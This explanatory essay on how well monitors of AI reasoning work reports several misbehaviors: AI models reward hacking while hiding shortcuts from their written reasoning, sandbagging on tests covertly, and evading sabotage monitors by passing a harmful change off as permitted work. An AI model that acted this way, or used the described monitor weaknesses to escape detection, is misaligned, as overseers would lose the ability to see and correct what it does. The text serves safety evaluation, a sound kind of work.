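The monitor's own record may not reveal this kind of decline, and can even improve. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally affecting the model's written reasoning.

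In a passage that Cheng quotes, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. As training went on, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end.

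The next table combines these figures. It starts from 100 shortcuts and assumes that their number grew at the same rate as the signs of them in the solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Frequency of hacking-related words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

Anyone who judged the model by what it wrote would have seen a large improvement, but the model was taking more shortcuts than before and leaving about four times as many unmentioned. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training strengthens whichever works. The monitor's record looked better because the training had removed the evidence the monitor relied on.

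The table also shows that the drop in hacking-related words overstates how much information the reasoning had lost. The number of shortcuts mentioned at all fell by only about 10%, so the model must have written about many of them more briefly. Word counts are therefore a poor measure of either the misbehavior or the quality of the monitor's input.

For an operability rule, the share of silent shortcuts matters most. A monitor that catches a shortcut only if the model mentions it in its reasoning could catch at most 89% of shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. In a test with 29 known shortcuts, it would miss about three at the start and about eleven at the end. Google could detect the decline because it had a second measure, signs of shortcuts in the solutions, that did not depend on whether the model mentioned them.

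In a similar run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the explanation. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect from a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its earlier behavior during training. Models trained with this penalty learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described solving the task properly. The penalty may have preserved the old style of reasoning while the behavior changed.

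OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have caught a smaller share of its misbehavior.

Evidence that doesn't depend on a monitor helps separate these explanations. Apollo Research counted how often each model falsified data labels in a simulated research task. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. This suggests that Astra behaved better, though Apollo considers Astra's low rates weak evidence because the model often wrote that it might be in a test.

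### Applying the rule to Astra

A company that wants to use Astra as an agent can start from its written specification, where the first entry is the monitor's function. Published results differ greatly between kinds of misbehavior, so each function needs its own entry.

The monitor's inputs are Astra's reasoning and actions. The specification should state whether the monitor receives the raw reasoning or only summaries, and how many runs may have no reasoning at all. The coding monitor's specification required a retest once more than 2% of runs had no chain of thought. Since Astra's reasoning is empty more often than Sol's, a company that switches from Sol to Astra could exceed that limit on the first day.

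The test results for Sol no longer count, because a new version of the watched model voids the test. The new tested range needs a minimum length of reasoning as well as a maximum. At longer lengths, Astra's reasoning was about as informative as Sol's in several tests, so a monitor might be operable for runs with 5,000 tokens of reasoning but inoperable for runs with 200.

The next step is to set the operability limit. OpenAI writes that it will not accept a decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behavior extends to new situations. It has not given a figure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a future model has crossed the limit. The example here uses a catch rate of 90%, shown with 95% confidence and no margin for drift.

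Even this lenient limit requires more cases than some published results contain. In the tests of misbehavior with a measurable outcome, OpenAI reports a result if it includes at least three positive cases. If a monitor catches all three, we can conclude only that its catch rate is probably above 37%. Such results are useful for comparing models across many tests, but one result alone can't show that a monitor is operable.

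With these entries, the company can decide on each function:

| Specified function | Published result | Status at a limit of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag escapes from a sandbox, reading reasoning and actions | No successful evasion, with 40 coding tasks and 10 flawed sandboxes | Operable if the 40 tasks count as separate cases |
| Page the security team about sabotage | Astra sometimes avoided the most urgent alert level | Inoperable |
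| Detect sabotage from the reasoning alone | Astra evaded the monitor much more often than Sol | Inoperable |
| Detect deliberate underperformance on tests | Less than 11% caught from the reasoning, about 2% or less from the full record | Inoperable |

The result in the first row depends on whether the company counts tasks or sandboxes. If Astra attempted an escape in all 40 tasks and the tasks are independent, a perfect score shows a catch rate above about 93%. If escapes from the same sandbox are so similar that each of the 10 sandboxes counts only once, the same score shows only a catch rate above about 74%. The company would then need to test 19 more kinds of sandbox without the monitor missing an escape.

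False alarms are another gap. For its sabotage tests on company code, OpenAI used a specialized monitor designed to catch as much sabotage as possible, with little concern for how many harmless runs it flagged. The monitor's near-perfect result shows that the record contains evidence of the sabotage. A company with 20,000 runs a day would still have to show that the monitor it uses can find this evidence without overwhelming its reviewers.

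The second row concerns OpenAI's production system, which ranks problems by urgency and pages the security team only for the highest rank. OpenAI expects the ranking to improve, but the function counts as inoperable until a test shows that the ranking has improved.

Each failed function needs its own required action. If the monitor can't detect deliberate underperformance, the company must not treat a clean report as evidence that the model was trying when it scored low on a test of dangerous abilities. It can treat the score as a lower bound on the model's ability and compare it with scores on related tests, since underperforming consistently across many tests is harder. If the paging function fails, reviewers can treat the next lower rank as urgent too. The company should not count a monitor that reads only the reasoning as a separate layer of protection.

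Other actions would improve the monitor's input. The company could run Astra with more reasoning effort, or accept the monitorability tax of using a smaller model that reasons longer. It could also ask Astra follow-up questions about what it had done and read the reasoning behind its replies. OpenAI found in 2025 that this made earlier models easier to monitor, but the company would have to test it on Astra before relying on it.

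OpenAI extended monitoring to all tool use by outside customers' copies of Astra, and it has no plans to offer a mode in which the model doesn't reason in writing. But its main reason for releasing Astra was that it respects safety restrictions more reliably than Sol. That may be a good reason to release a model, but it doesn't make the monitor operable.

The tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently in them than in real use. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on a set of impossible coding tasks, the monitor's catch rate fell. Astra could not make itself more monitorable on request. This is only partly reassuring, because the monitor would still look better than it is if a model were as monitorable as usual in tests but less so in real use.

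### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI expects to soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehavior if later models show similar declines. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies that the evidence should lower confidence now. He adds that the decline also weakens some other findings in the system card that rely on Astra's reasoning, such as how often the model thinks about being graded.

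Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper and now works at OpenAI, also calls the trend concerning. But he says OpenAI's monitors, which read both reasoning and actions, still work reliably. He adds that OpenAI found no successful evasion when Astra needed written reasoning to complete a task.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the monitor is meant to detect. For attacks on computer systems, the actions alone are usually incriminating, and OpenAI's results support Korbak, although the number of independent cases may be small. The results support Mowshowitz on deliberate underperformance, where reading the actions helps a monitor little because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not it is deliberate. OpenAI describes this as a current limitation, writing that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

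The phrase "still work reliably" is also too broad for subtler misbehavior. Monitors that read both inputs did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths in the ordinary tests. In at least one sabotage run, Astra got past a specialized monitor that had the full record by presenting the harmful change as part of permitted work.

A second disagreement is about how far the risk extends. OpenAI suggests that it may be largely limited to harmful tasks that a model can do without written reasoning. Mowshowitz objects that a model could write down the harmless-looking parts of a harmful plan and leave out the rest. Korbak and colleagues allowed for the same possibility in 2025. The test with secret mathematics problems can't rule out this possibility, because a mathematical calculation stands out in a coding task, while much of the reasoning needed to sabotage software would look like ordinary programming.

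Korbak attributes the decline to a jump in the model's intelligence, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains all of it, partly because the decline is larger than the earlier trend would predict. He also notes that Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more computation before it writes each token. OpenAI believes this design has had little effect on monitorability.

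The cause doesn't affect whether a monitor is operable today, but it does affect how much drift to expect. If greater ability is responsible, each new model will probably be harder to monitor, and a developer should plan for that when setting the margin in its operability limit. If a particular design or training choice is responsible, the developer may be able to reverse it.

### Activation probes as a fallback

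When a model's reasoning becomes less informative, a probe can still read its internal activations. The model produces these even when it writes nothing, and it may not be able to control them even if it can control its wording. Taylor reports that developers are starting to use simple probes for some purposes in production. OpenAI is studying activation monitoring as one alternative to reading the chain of thought.

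Using only actions, the coding monitor caught 71% of dangerous runs in its weakest band. Adding a probe that caught 70% of the runs this monitor misses would raise the combined catch rate to 91%, but a probe that caught only 40% of them would raise it to 83%, which is below the requirement. The developer therefore has to measure the probe on the runs the monitor misses, since a probe could have a high overall catch rate by finding the same easy cases. If the monitor and the probe each flagged a different 0.5% of harmless runs, reviewers would also have about 200 false alarms a day, twice what the specification allows.

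The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring caught only 2.1% of deliberate underperformance on the coding benchmark, so a probe would need a catch rate of almost 90% by itself.

Known cases for such a test are hard to produce. A developer can tell a model to underperform, as OpenAI did, and delete the instruction from the transcript before a text monitor reads it. This doesn't work for a probe, because the instruction still affects the model's activations, and the probe may learn to recognize the instruction instead of the underperformance. The developer would need some cases in which the model underperforms without an instruction, for example after special training.

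A probe therefore needs its own specified function, tested range and operability limit. It also needs a new test for each version of the model it monitors. The test should include runs without written reasoning, because the developer will need the probe most in those cases.
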